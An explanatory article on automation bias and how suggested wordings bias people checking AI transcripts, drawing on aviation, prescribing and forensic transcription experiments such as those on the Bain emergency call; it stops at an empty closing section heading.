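# How suggestions bias people who check AI outputs, and how to measure automation bias

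## What suggestion, anchoring and automation bias mean in a checking task

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability justifies, and to give contrary evidence too little. Research on it began in fields such as aviation and healthcare, which relied on automated tools long before present-day AI. It now concerns anyone who checks AI outputs, because they usually see the system's answer before forming their own, and seeing it may influence their judgement of whether it is correct.

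Suppose a speech-recognition system transcribes a noisy phone call and produces the line "Send the bill on Monday", but the speaker really said "Send Bill on Monday." The two sentences mean quite different things, but they differ by only one short unstressed syllable, which traffic noise can easily cover. A checker (the person who decides whether an AI output is right and may correct it) reads the line, plays the recording, and accepts the line or changes it. The system's line is a suggestion, which means a proposed wording that the checker sees before giving a final judgement. If she accepts it, the mistake stays in the record with a person's approval.

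Jurors do a version of this task when they hear an indistinct covert recording with a transcript in hand. According to Fraser and Loakes, judges tell them to listen carefully and use the transcript only as an aid, rather than simply accept it. It is doubtful that jurors can read a proposed wording and still listen independently of it, as this instruction assumes. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) report that a demonstrably inaccurate police transcript can influence both what listeners perceive and what they think about a speaker's guilt.

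### Expectation and signal

Ordinary listening combines what psychologists call bottom-up processing, in which the signal shapes what a person perceives, and top-down processing, in which expectation does. In the example, the bottom-up part is whatever trace of "the" survives in the sound. The top-down part is the checker's English, her knowledge that people send bills, and the line she has just read.

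How much listeners rely on context depends on how clear the recording is. *Semantic Predictability Facilitates Comprehension of Degraded Speech in a Graded Manner* summarises experiments in which Obleser and colleagues varied how degraded spoken sentences were and how predictable their wording was. Predictable words were easier to recognise when the speech was moderately degraded, but predictability made little difference when the speech was clear or almost unintelligible. The experiments varied the context within the sentence rather than giving listeners a written suggestion, so they apply to transcripts only by analogy. Still, they give some reason to expect that a suggestion is most likely to mislead a checker when the recording is partly intelligible, which is also when she most needs help.

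Researchers also disagree about the stage at which expectation affects what a listener reports. *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* (Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues, 2013) describes two accounts. On the top-down account, knowing the words alters early processing of the sound itself. On the strictly bottom-up account, early processing is unchanged, and the listener combines sound and knowledge only at a late stage of decision. A checker will therefore write down "the" whether she hears the word or hears an unclear sound and decides that it must have been "the".

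### Four routes to the same accepted mistake

Priming is the effect of a suggestion or context on what a person perceives or reports perceiving. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, uses the word this way for listeners who have seen the words that a police transcript suggests. In the phone-call example, the checker reads "the bill", plays the recording, and reports hearing "the". Priming doesn't require a machine, since a colleague's written guess could prime her too. A correct suggestion can also prime a listener, and may help her.

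Anchoring is the influence of a first value or answer on a later judgement, beyond what the information in it justifies. It is easiest to see with quantities. Suppose the software also reports five speakers on the call, and a checker who would have counted three by herself settles on four. Some movement is sensible, because the software's count carries information, and only the movement beyond that is anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, in which the anchor was irrelevant to the question, so any influence was excess. An AI's estimate is seldom irrelevant, which makes the excess much harder to isolate. Wordings may anchor too. A checker might try "send the bills" and "sent the bill" but never move far enough from the first version to reach "send Bill".

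Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Suppose the checker believes, from earlier in the call, that it concerns an unpaid invoice. The software has wrongly written "Send the bill on Monday", and she replays the line until she hears something like "the". She formed her belief from the call, not from the software's transcript. If the software had correctly written "Send Bill on Monday", the same belief would have inclined her to change it. Confirmation bias can therefore lead a checker either to accept the AI's answer or to reject it.

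Automation bias covers two different lapses. Someone checking a transcript may not play the recording at all, or she may play it twice, hear no "the" where the transcript has one, and leave the line alone because the software is usually right. The classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", so it includes failing to process information as well as failing to seek it. The distinction has some support outside transcription. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which some people followed wrong automated advice even though they had looked at all the information that would have exposed the error.

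Researchers distinguish these terms differently. Rosbach and colleagues, who studied pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images, treat anchoring on a machine's advice as a facet of automation bias. They treat confirmation bias separately, as selective information processing. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies and found several in which confirmation bias explained the results better than automation bias did. In one of these, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants judged whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to act on a low algorithmic score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch one, a difference that general deference to the algorithm would not produce.

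Another related term is automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) describes it as occurring when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. Romeo and Conti use the term interchangeably with automation bias, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct.

The distinctions matter in practice because accepting "the bill" may call for different remedies depending on the cause. A checker primed by the suggestion may really hear "the". If so, she has no contrary evidence to underweight, and advice to trust the software less gives her little to act on. A checker who heard no "the" but deferred to the software anyway could follow that advice at once.

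### Commission, omission and the two-by-two table

The literature divides automation errors into two types, which *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, defines. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive or warning without verifying it, or despite contradictory information. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. Accepting "the bill" is a commission error. It would be an omission error if the software left out a second voice on the call murmuring "not this Monday" and the checker didn't notice the gap.

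The terms "omission error" and "commission error" are slightly misleading because they don't depend on whether a person acts. In the study by Lyell and colleagues, a commission error meant *not* prescribing a safe drug because the software had raised a false alarm about it. "Omission" refers to the checker's omission, not to words missing from the transcript.

Skitka's first experiment shows both forms. Eighty students worked through simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges and other instruments were always accurate. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong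 directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Underestimating an aid evidently does not prevent people from following it. The aided students also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, against about 84 for unaided students. An aid can cause new errors and still improve overall performance, so a high total score does not rule out automation bias.

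For a checking task it helps to cross two facts, whether the output was right and what the checker did with it:

| | Checker accepts the output | Checker rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Overcorrection |
| **Output is wrong** | Undercorrection | Correct rejection |

Undercorrection is accepting an output that is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. Overcorrection is rejecting an output that is right, and its rate is the share of right outputs that the checker rejects. Suppose software transcribes 40 lines and gets 30 right and 10 wrong. If the checker accepts 6 of the wrong lines and rejects 3 of the right ones, her undercorrection rate is 60% and her overcorrection rate is 10%. She decided correctly on 31 of the 40 lines, only one more than if she had accepted every line without listening to the audio.

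Both classic errors can fall in the lower left cell. A line with a wrong word and a line with a missing phrase are both wrong outputs, and the checker let both stand. "Output" in the table means only the AI's output. A doctor who withholds a safe drug after a false alarm has wrongly rejected the prescription, but she has accepted the alarm, which is the AI's output, so the case counts as undercorrection. The table scores only the decision to accept or reject. A checker who strikes out "the bill" and writes "the pill" has correctly rejected a wrong line but replaced it with another wrong line, so a study has to score the replacement separately.

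### When an accepted mistake is evidence of bias

Automation bias would show up in the lower left cell, but counting the cases there does not measure it. The checker might have made the same mistake without the AI, or she might have had good reason to trust an AI that happened to be wrong on this line.

Lyell and colleagues show how much the first possibility can matter. They gave 120 medical students nine simulated prescribing cases, each with one dangerous prescription among safe ones. In some cases the software raised correct alerts, in some it gave none, and in some it missed the dangerous prescription and flagged a safe one. The students could consult a drug reference throughout.

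| Lyell and colleagues | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which students missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Cases in which students withheld the safe comparison drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The two error rates in the last column are similar, but the wrong alerts caused much more of the error for safe drugs than for missed dangers. Students given wrong alerts missed the danger in nearly four cases out of five. Students working without alerts missed it in almost half of their cases, so the wrong alerts account for the difference, about 29 percentage points. Students seldom withheld safe drugs without an alert, so the wrong alerts account for about 57 points of that error rate.

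Skitka's figure for wrong directives has no such comparison, because students without the aid received no directives. In the transcript example, the comparison would be the number of listeners who write "send the bill" from the recording alone. If most would, a checker's acceptance of that line is very weak evidence that the AI influenced them.

It is harder to account for cases where the checker has good reason to trust the software. Suppose the software gets 95 lines in 100 right, and the noise on this line is too heavy for anyone to settle whether there was a "the". Keeping the software's wording is then reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. Skitka and Lyell and colleagues largely ruled out this justification by telling participants which source to believe, which was the gauges in the first experiment and the drug reference in the second. A person checking a noisy recording has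 no such authority. Her only evidence against the software is what she hears, and she knows that her hearing is fallible. A standard for how far she may reasonably rely on the AI therefore has to account for the reliability of both the software and her hearing.

Romeo and Conti found that agreement with incorrect AI recommendations was the most common measure of automation bias in the studies they reviewed. Used alone, this measure does not separate automation bias from the effects of task difficulty or justified trust.

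Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the broadest recent summary in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They discuss automation bias under risks to human autonomy. They cite evidence of both classic errors in aviation and monitoring tasks with older automation, and of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They write that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Among possible remedies, they mention giving users accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly and deliberately, which can counteract anchoring on a first suggestion. They add that how well remedies work depends heavily on context, and that researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice.

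In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people annotated material with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI. The effect of attitudes fits automation bias well, but the effect of effort is more ambiguous, because a checker who spots a mistake and doesn't want to type the correction might leave it whether a machine or a colleague had made it.

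## What listeners report hearing after a wording is suggested

The best-known experiments on suggested wordings use recordings from criminal cases, in which police wrote down what they believed they heard and other people then listened with those words in mind. Nobody told the listeners in these experiments that the words came from software, but their task was otherwise much like checking an AI transcript.

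### The crisis call

In 1994 David Bain, a young man in Dunedin, New Zealand, called the emergency services to report that he had found his parents and siblings murdered. A year later a jury convicted him of the murders. Most of the call was easy to understand, and nobody at the trial noticed anything special about four seconds of heavy breathing in it (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021, *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*).

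In 2007, a detective preparing for Bain's retrial played the recording of the 1994 emergency call in a sound studio and thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing. The ambulance officer who took the call had not heard those words. After learning of the detective's interpretation, he listened again and heard "I shot the prick I shot". *Sounds on 111 call irrelevant* in the Otago Daily Times quotes him as saying he was "stunned that I hadn't heard the words previously".

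Fraser and Kinoshita write that phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the detective had misheard. Press accounts of the court's judgment make the experts sound more guarded. According to the Otago Daily Times, two experts for the prosecution reported that a listener could hear the disputed words "with a little effort", but that the sound might be only a distressed breath. They thought that neither an expert nor a layperson could settle the matter by listening, and it would be dangerous to put the detective's reading to a jury. Their first attempt at a transcript, which the media lawyer Price (2009) quotes in *Breathless reporting?*, had a tentative "I can't" at this point, and an expert for the defence first heard "I can't breathe". Nobody knows what Bain said, if he said anything, so the experiments with this recording measure how often people report words that the sound barely supports,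 rather than how often they mishear a known sentence.

The Supreme Court ordered the four seconds cut from the recording, and the retrial jury acquitted Bain in 2009 without hearing them. The recording then became public, so researchers could ask what might have happened if the jury had heard the breathing and read the detective's words.

Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011), in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, played the recording to 190 people. They revealed evidence about the case in stages, roughly as in a trial, and tracked what the listeners heard at each stage. Partway through, they randomly divided the listeners into two groups and suggested "I shot the prick" to only one group. Hardly anyone in either group had heard the phrase before then. Fraser reports in a summary for participants, *Interpretation of a Crisis Call - Results* (2011), that about 30% of the group that received the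 suggestion went on to hear it.

At the end, the researchers told the listeners the full story, including that the experts had rejected the phrase. This correction led about half of those who had heard the phrase to stop hearing it, leaving roughly 15% of their group who still did. The other group first encountered the phrase in this account of its rejection, and 14% of them heard it. So about as many people heard the phrase when it was only described as a mistake as when it was suggested and then withdrawn.

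Listeners who heard the phrase also tended strongly to find the caller guilty, even though they knew by then that a jury had acquitted him. This correlation alone doesn't show that the suggested words influenced their verdicts. Some listeners had said they did not trust the caller before they knew of any murder or disputed words, and they too tended to find him guilty. Distrust could have made listeners more likely both to hear a confession and to find him guilty. Comparing the verdicts of the two randomised groups would be a better test of the transcript's influence.

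### Two phrases for the same four seconds

Fraser and Kinoshita returned to the recording to see whether suggesting a more plausible alternative would keep listeners from hearing the disputed phrase. The participants were two groups of 25 students at the Australian National University, mostly from an introductory course in forensic linguistics. They listened online to a 15-second extract, which they could replay as often as they liked. They also had a transcript of the conversation around the breathing, with the breathing marked only as a section of interest.

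The students first listened without any suggestion about what the section contained. They reported whether they heard any words, wrote down the words or described the sound, and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. The researchers then told them that some people think they hear a certain phrase, asked them to listen again, and asked whether they thought he "might have said" it. Students who answered no wrote down what they heard instead. Everyone then repeated this procedure with a second phrase. One group saw "I shot the prick" and then "I can't breathe", and the other group saw them in the opposite order.

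No student heard "I shot the prick" before it was suggested. When it was the first phrase they saw, about half of the group accepted it, nearly all of them with confidence. All but one of the students who accepted it changed their minds when they then saw "I can't breathe". Another group saw "I can't breathe" first, and 84% accepted it. Even so, about half of that group accepted "I shot the prick" when they saw it next.

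"I can't breathe" fits the sound better. About a third of the students heard it without help, including 36% of the group that was later shown "I shot the prick" first. After seeing that phrase, only 16% of the group still heard "I can't breathe". This rose to 68% when the researchers suggested "I can't breathe", compared with 84% in the group that saw that wording first. Fraser and Kinoshita take this as a sign that a wrong but persuasive wording distracts people from a better one. But with 25 students in each group, the gap between 84% and 68% is four people, and a gap of that size would occur by chance fairly often. The researchers mention a similar finding from the larger 2011 experiment, which adds some support.

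The second listening gives a more telling comparison. Of the 25 students who saw "I can't breathe", 21 accepted it, while only four of the 25 who saw "I shot the prick" heard "I can't breathe". Both groups had already heard the recording once without a suggestion, so extra listening can't explain the difference. The form of the question probably explains part of it, because students who saw "I can't breathe" only had to say yes, whereas the others had to come up with the phrase themselves.

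The word "might" in the question also makes the answers harder to interpret. A student could hear nothing but breath, feel unable to rule the phrase out, and truthfully answer yes. If she then said she was confident, she might have meant only that the phrase was possible. The acceptance figures probably include some people who would not have written the phrase down as what they heard. We also can't tell from these answers whether the others really heard the phrase or only decided that it must be there.

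The number of students who heard no words fell from 19 before any suggestion to seven after the first suggestion and six after the second. "No words" may well have been the right answer. Suggesting any phrase implies that there are words to hear, and this seems to have influenced even students who did not accept the suggested phrase. But some of them might have begun to hear words just by listening again, and the experiment had no group that listened again without a suggestion.

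### A phrase invented for the experiment

An earlier experiment by Fraser, published in 2018, comes closer to having such a group. She used one minute of a covert recording from a murder trial. It was so indistinct that the transcripts listeners made without help had little in common except the word "money". The police transcript contained the line "At the start we made a pact", which helped to convict the defendant. Fraser's earlier phonetic work had found that line to be wrong. She made up the phrase "Adelaide bank account" for a different passage in the same minute, because a few of the syllables there sounded vaguely like it.

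Seventy-six native English speakers first transcribed the recording without any suggested wording. Fraser then gave each of them one of the two phrases at random and asked them to find it in the recording. Afterwards they could transcribe it again, and 61 did.

| Fraser's 2018 experiment | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the full phrase when listening cold | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
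| Located it in the expected passage after the suggestion | 37 of 37 | 11 of 39 |
| Wrote it there in the second transcript | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |

Every listener Fraser asked to find the invented phrase reported finding it, and 25 of the 37 said they definitely heard it. Asking people to find a phrase implies that it is there, which is even more leading than asking whether someone might have said it. The second transcripts are better evidence because listeners had to write the words themselves. Fewer listeners wrote the phrase than reported finding it, but the number was still high.

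The two phrases belonged to different passages, so each group also shows what people wrote for a passage when no wording had been suggested. Of the 31 people who saw only the "pact" line and transcribed again, four wrote "Adelaide bank account" in full, compared with 24 of the 30 who had seen that phrase. A few people therefore seem to have heard the phrase without help when they listened again. Nobody who saw only "Adelaide bank account" wrote anything like the "pact" line.

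The invented phrase also affected what people wrote elsewhere in the recording. In the passage that supposedly contained the "pact" line, two of the 76 listeners wrote "bank" when they listened without a suggested wording. After seeing "Adelaide bank account", 11 of 30 did. Some said they could hear more now that they knew what the recording was about. Similarly, a wrong word in one line of an AI transcript could lead a checker to mishear another line that the software had left blank.

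Fraser attributes the difference between the two phrases to plausibility. A quarter of the listeners given no suggestion had written "bank account" without "Adelaide", whereas she reports that none of the hundreds of people who have heard this recording in her research came up with the "pact" line unaided. Plausibility can't be the whole explanation, since nobody in the 2021 experiment heard "I shot the prick" without prompting either, yet about half accepted it. The number of people who hear a phrase unprompted therefore doesn't reliably predict how many will accept it when they see it.

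Listeners who know about a case can come to accept a suggested wording that fits the sound poorly. In *Forensic Transcription*, Fraser describes a 2014 experiment in which she and Stevenson suggested the "pact" line with and without a story resembling the one told at the trial. The suggestion had a weak effect without the story, but a majority of listeners who were given the story accepted the line, and many then relied on it when they judged the speaker guilty. Their reasoning was circular, because they treated the recording as confirmation of the story they had used to interpret it.

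### Clearer audio and repeated listening

Suggestions can lead people to report words in a sound that is probably not speech. A 2016 film about the murder of JonBenét Ramsey included noise from the end of an emergency call and claimed that audio enhancement had revealed four spoken phrases in it. In *'Enhancing' forensic audio can mislead juries in criminal trials* (2019), Fraser argues that the noise was probably the call-taker typing and that the phrases came from police who had listened to a cassette copy of the call in the 1990s.

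Fraser played 78 people either the original or the enhanced version of the film. Her conference paper, *How 'Enhanced' Forensic Audio Is Evaluated in Criminal Trials*, reports that only a quarter of them heard any speech before she suggested a wording, and that nobody heard anything remotely like the four phrases. When she suggested the phrases, 44% claimed to hear at least one, including 63% of those listening to the enhanced version and 24% of those listening to the original.

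The enhancement had not helped anyone find the phrases without a suggestion, so it seems to have made the suggestion easier to believe but the sound no more informative. In another experiment in the same paper by Fraser, sixty people heard a recording whose true content Fraser knew, and most of them judged the enhanced version clearer. When half transcribed the enhanced version and half the original, 80% of the enhanced group wrote down some words, compared with 47% of the original group. Apart from the word "fish", neither group's transcripts resembled what the speaker had said. Cleaning up an audio file before checking a transcript may therefore make someone more willing to settle on a wording but no better at finding the right one.

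Conor Clements extended the film experiment in 2020 for an honours thesis with 182 participants, which he described in his *Research Report*. All of them heard the enhanced version throughout. Before any wording was suggested, only 6.6% had any opinion about the words. Clements then suggested the film's four phrases to some participants and four phrases of his own to the rest. Majorities of 58%, 67% and 70% reported hearing three of the film's phrases. His own phrases had a weaker effect. He thinks this may be because he had matched the individual sounds of the film's phrases but not their rhythm and melody. If he is right, checkers may find it harder to reject a wrong line with the right number of beats than one that only shares some consonants and vowels with the recording.

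He next told half of the participants, falsely, that they were about to hear an enhanced version, and asked the others simply to listen again. Acceptance of the suggested phrases rose in both groups, but it rose more among those who had only been asked to listen again. Conscientious listeners replay a recording when in doubt, but these participants did so with a wrong phrase already in mind. Participants with some training in linguistics were no less susceptible than the others, and on average they were more confident in the wrong wording.

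### Limits of the experiments

These results come from a few recordings, and mostly from one circle of researchers, who also campaign for courts to change how they handle such evidence. They chose several of the recordings because someone had already made a striking and doubtful claim about them. Ordinary unclear speech may lead to fewer such errors. In the 2018 experiment alone, the share of people who located the suggested phrase in the expected passage ranged from 28% to 100%, so these results don't give a typical effect size that would apply to another recording, let alone to an AI transcript.

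The participants were not typical either. Most of the 2021 students were young, had good hearing and were studying linguistics, and Fraser found her 2018 listeners through email lists and personal contacts. Fraser and Kinoshita argue that their students were better placed than jurors to resist a wrong phrase, because they knew the experiment was about perception, had heard the recording before any wording was suggested, could replay it freely and knew nothing about the crime. The "pact" line had a stronger effect when listeners knew a story, which supports the argument about the crime. The other advantages are less certain, because people who know they are in a perception experiment may also guess what the researcher expects, and a wrong answer had no consequences for these participants.

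Another limit is that all the suggested phrases were wrong or unproven. Courts use transcripts because a correct one can help people follow speech they couldn't make out alone, and transcription software could help in the same way. The experiments demonstrate undercorrection, but they cannot show whether a mostly correct transcript does more good than harm.

### Why careful listening does not remove the effect

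Courts have long known that a police transcript may be wrong. *Acoustic injustice* (Fraser and Loakes, 2020) describes how Australian courts try to keep errors from misleading a jury. Defence lawyers compare the transcript with the recording and raise any disagreement. If the two sides can't settle it, the judge listens to the recording and may exclude a misleading transcript. Otherwise the jury receives the transcript, or competing versions, with the judge's instruction to listen carefully. At each stage, someone checks the words by listening for them and treats a feeling of having heard them as evidence that they are there.

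The judge's instruction to listen to the recording helps with jurors who would otherwise have taken the detective's word without listening. But a juror already knows what the detective heard, and if she then seems to hear his words too, she can follow the instruction and still reach the wrong answer. She can't know what she would have heard otherwise, because she never listened without knowing his version. Fraser compares the effect to misheard song lyrics. The comedian Peter Kay gets audiences to hear "just let me staple the vicar" in a pop song, even though they know nobody sang it.

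Confidence is no better as a check. Many of Fraser and Kinoshita's students were confident that they heard no words, or other words, and moments later were confident about "I shot the prick". Most completed the survey in under 15 minutes. Even allowing for the vague question, people can't use their confidence to tell which answer is right if they can be confident in incompatible answers so close together.

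Australian law treats a detective as an "ad hoc expert" on a recording because he has listened to it many times. Clements's results suggest that repeated listening may instead strengthen a mistake, at least when the listener already has a wording in mind. Giving the jury an alternative transcript has its own difficulty, because the jury's choice could depend partly on which version it reads last. Nearly everyone who had accepted "I shot the prick" abandoned it after seeing "I can't breathe", but about half of the people who saw the phrases in the other order switched to "I shot the prick", the disputed phrase.

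In the Bain case, the trial judge and the Court of Appeal judges listened to the disputed sounds, believed that the words were there to be heard, and would have let the jury listen without a transcript. The Supreme Court judges unanimously excluded the sounds without listening to them, relying on the experts' opinions and legal argument. *Sounds and unsoundness* (2009), a commentary on the ruling, explains that three of them held that nobody had shown the sounds to be relevant, while two thought them relevant but inadmissible. Price wonders whether the Supreme Court should have heard the evidence, or whether not hearing it made the judgment more dispassionate. One case can't answer that, and the courts also disagreed about the law.

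Longer case histories show that wrong transcripts can pass every safeguard. In the "pact" case, the defence objected to the police wording, the judge listened and the jury received the usual instruction, and the man went to prison for 30 years. *The Eastman transcripts* (2024) describes a 1995 Australian murder trial where experts on both sides criticised the police transcripts, but the judge checked them against the audio and let the jury use them. The transcript prosecutors prepared for a 2018 retrial kept few of the incriminating lines. The second jury acquitted the defendant, though by then the prosecution could also no longer rely on other important evidence. The paper, whose author discloses having been the defence's expert at the retrial, argues that checking a transcript can itself prime a listener to hear what it contains. Neither case shows how often the safeguards fail, or what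 the juries would have decided without the transcripts.

None of these experiments compared listeners who were given the judge's instruction with listeners who weren't, so the evidence against it is indirect. The 2011 listeners learned that the experts had rejected the phrase, which is stronger than a caution, yet about half of those who had heard it continued to hear it. Asking people to do more than listen may help a little. In Fraser's 2018 experiment, everyone located the invented phrase when she asked them to look for it, but six of the 30 who then transcribed the recording again did not write the phrase in full.

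## Whether a suggestion changes the hearing or only the answer

The students who accepted "I shot the prick" in Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment may have begun to hear those words in the breathing, or the suggestion may only have made them more willing to say yes, without changing what they heard.

Both explanations predict the same answer, so a test has to measure how the recording sounds to the listener or vary when the suggestion arrives. If a suggestion changes perception, the recording should sound different, and the suggestion should work best when it arrives in time to affect the processing of the sound. If a suggestion changes only the answer, the recording should sound the same, and timing should matter little, because a listener can remember her impression of a sound for several seconds and reinterpret it when she sees the suggested wording.

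### Written words and degraded speech

Sohoglu and colleagues tested the prediction about timing. They degraded recordings of single words by noise-vocoding, which replaces the fine detail of speech with noise but keeps the rise and fall of loudness in a chosen number of frequency bands. More bands make the word clearer. In pilot tests, listeners identified about 3% of words with two bands, 17% with four and 68% with eight.

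In the first experiment, 19 people rated the clarity of each spoken word from 1 to 8. Text appeared on a screen either 800 milliseconds before the word began or 800 milliseconds after it began, when most of the words had ended. The text was the spoken word, a different word or a row of x's. Compared with the x's, the spoken word made the speech seem clearer and a different word made it seem less clear. The text had a larger effect when it came before the speech.

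The researchers expected this difference if text alters how people process the sound. Echoic memory, the raw trace of a sound, seems to last only 200 to 300 milliseconds, so listeners would have to read the word before the trace fades. The second experiment, with 14 people, varied the timing more finely, from 1.6 seconds before the word began to 1.6 seconds after. The advantage of matching over mismatching text was steady whenever the text came first, but declined once the text appeared more than about 120 milliseconds after the speech began. Reading a word takes roughly another 100 milliseconds, so the decline began at about the time the trace should have been fading.

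Sohoglu and colleagues infer that knowing the word changes early processing of the sound. But a clarity rating is itself a report, and listeners might have given less weight to text that arrived late. The researchers reply that people don't reliably do this when they can take their time, as these listeners could. They also cite brain recordings in which matching text changed activity first in frontal regions and then in auditory regions.

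Asilador and Llano (2021), in *Top-Down Inference in the Auditory System*, describe an experiment in which reading "mashed" before an unclear "potatoes" altered an early electrical response that researchers associate with the primary auditory cortex. They acknowledge that some researchers still defend a purely bottom-up account. The evidence favours a change in perception for degraded single words, but it doesn't rule out that the suggestion also affects the answer, especially since late text still seems to have had some effect, though a weaker one.

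The third experiment is the closest to checking a transcript. Another group of 19 people read a word, heard a word, rated how clear the spoken word was and said whether the two were the same. Some pairs differed by a single consonant, such as "pie" and "tie" or "lisp" and "list". Listeners called these near misses "the same" more than half the time with two or four bands, and about half the time even with eight. They also rated the speech as clearer after reading a near miss than after reading a completely different word. Many speech-recognition errors are presumably near misses too, so a checker who reads a wrong word could hear the audio as clear and take that as confirmation.

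The timing results also imply that if a checker plays the recording before reading the software's line, the line comes too late to have its full effect on that first hearing. But when she replays the recording, she already knows the line, as Fraser and Kinoshita's students did when they listened again after seeing a phrase.

### Why answers and confidence don't settle it

Suppose someone sits in a dark room and reports whenever she sees a faint light. If an experimenter starts charging her for every light she misses, she will report more lights, but we can't tell from her answers whether she sees more. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*. They devised a way to tell whether a person sees more or only reports more.

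The researchers showed 138 students a series of lines. On some trials the students judged whether the line was longer or shorter than a reference line, and on others they reproduced its length as they had experienced it. They learned which task to do only after the line had disappeared. The researchers tried to influence each student in one of three ways. One group saw arrowheads on the lines, which create a well-known illusion of length. A second group saw one kind of line more often, and a third lost more for one kind of mistake. The researchers told the second and third groups about these arrangements.

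The table gives the size of each shift in standard deviations, so 0 means no effect and 1 is large.

| Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues (2023) | Shift in answers | Shift in reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads on the line | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| One kind of line more common | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| One kind of mistake more costly | 1.08 | −0.12 |

All three influences changed the answers, but only the arrowheads clearly changed the lengths that students reproduced. The usual calculation separates sensitivity (how well people tell two things apart) from criterion (how much evidence they need before giving a particular answer). It can't distinguish a change in perception from a change in only the answer, because a change in perception can also appear as a change in criterion.

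Asking people how sure they are doesn't settle the matter either. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, repeated the comparison with confidence ratings and analysed data from 204 people. Confidence shifted under all three influences, even when people rated it only after giving their answer. The illusion affected confidence more than it affected answers, while the other two influences did the opposite. That difference might eventually help researchers identify changes in perception, but it came from an exploratory analysis.

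An AI transcript may influence a checker in both ways. It supplies particular words, like the text in the degraded-speech experiments, and it implies that those words are probably right. That implication resembles being told which kind of line is more common, which changed only the students' answers. The analogy is loose, because the students could see the lines clearly and only had to judge their length. The reproduction task would also be hard to adapt to speech, since a listener who repeats a phrase aloud is again reporting words.

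### Expecting a voice and expecting particular words

Ghost hunters record short, unclear noises and interpret them as messages from the dead. In *Auditory Pareidolia*, Nees and Phillips (2014) played such noises from a television programme to 27 psychology students to test whether a description of the research could influence what they reported. They told some students that the experiment was about paranormal voices and others that it was about understanding speech, but did not suggest to either group what any voice was saying. The students also heard clear speech, speech obscured by noise, and noise alone.

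*Hearing ghost voices relies on pseudoscience and fallibility of human perception* (Nees, 2015) reports that participants who expected paranormal voices reported a voice in 48% of the ghost recordings, compared with 34% for the other participants. For speech obscured by noise, the figures were 58% and 40%. The description made no difference for clear speech, where nearly everyone reported a voice, or for plain noise, where almost nobody did.

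These answers fit either explanation: the suggestion could have changed what participants heard, or only made them more willing to say yes. Participants who were only more willing to say yes might still have said no to plain noise, because nothing in it resembled a voice. The obscured speech did contain voices, so saying yes more often there also meant being right more often.

Williams and Blagrove (2022) repeated the experiment in *Paranormal experiences, sensory-processing sensitivity, and the priming of pareidolia*, using the same recordings and 61 people, 30 of whom read that the experiment was about the voices of ghosts. The groups did not differ overall. A study of this size would very likely have detected an overall effect as big as the original one, although small studies such as the original often overestimate effects.

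The failure to replicate is clearer for obscured speech than for the ghost recordings. For obscured speech, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 15 percentage points fewer voices in the ghost group to 7 points more, which excludes the original difference of 18 points. For the ghost recordings, it ran from 4 points fewer to 15 more, so an effect as large as the original 14 points remains possible. The ghost group did report more voices in the ghost recordings than in the obscured speech, while the other group showed no such difference. But this contrast between the groups only just reached statistical significance, in an analysis that left out clear speech and plain noise.

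Some participants may have missed the one-sentence description in the instructions. When asked at the end, only seven people in the ghost group said they had guessed the nature of the study, although Williams and Blagrove think others may have misunderstood the question.

This weak and uncertain effect doesn't cast much doubt on the experiments with suggested phrases, because a general description may lead people to expect a voice but gives them no words to listen for. When Nees and Phillips's participants heard a voice in a ghost recording, only 13% agreed on what it said. In the later study, nine of 984 guesses matched the ghost hunters' own interpretations. By contrast, most of the people who transcribed Fraser's recording again after seeing "Adelaide bank account" wrote down that phrase. A specific suggestion can lead many people to the same wrong answer, so if two checkers have both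 read the AI's line, their agreement is weak evidence that the line is right.

Williams and Blagrove's data also contain a small hint that specific words matter more. Their obscured recordings were noisy copies of the clear ones, and because the order was random, people sometimes heard the clear version first. The 40 participants whose playing order the researchers could recover detected a voice in 50% of the obscured recordings when they had already heard the clear version, and in 44% when they hadn't. Practice could explain some of this difference, because obscured recordings that followed their clear versions tended to come later in the session.

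### What the difference means for a checker

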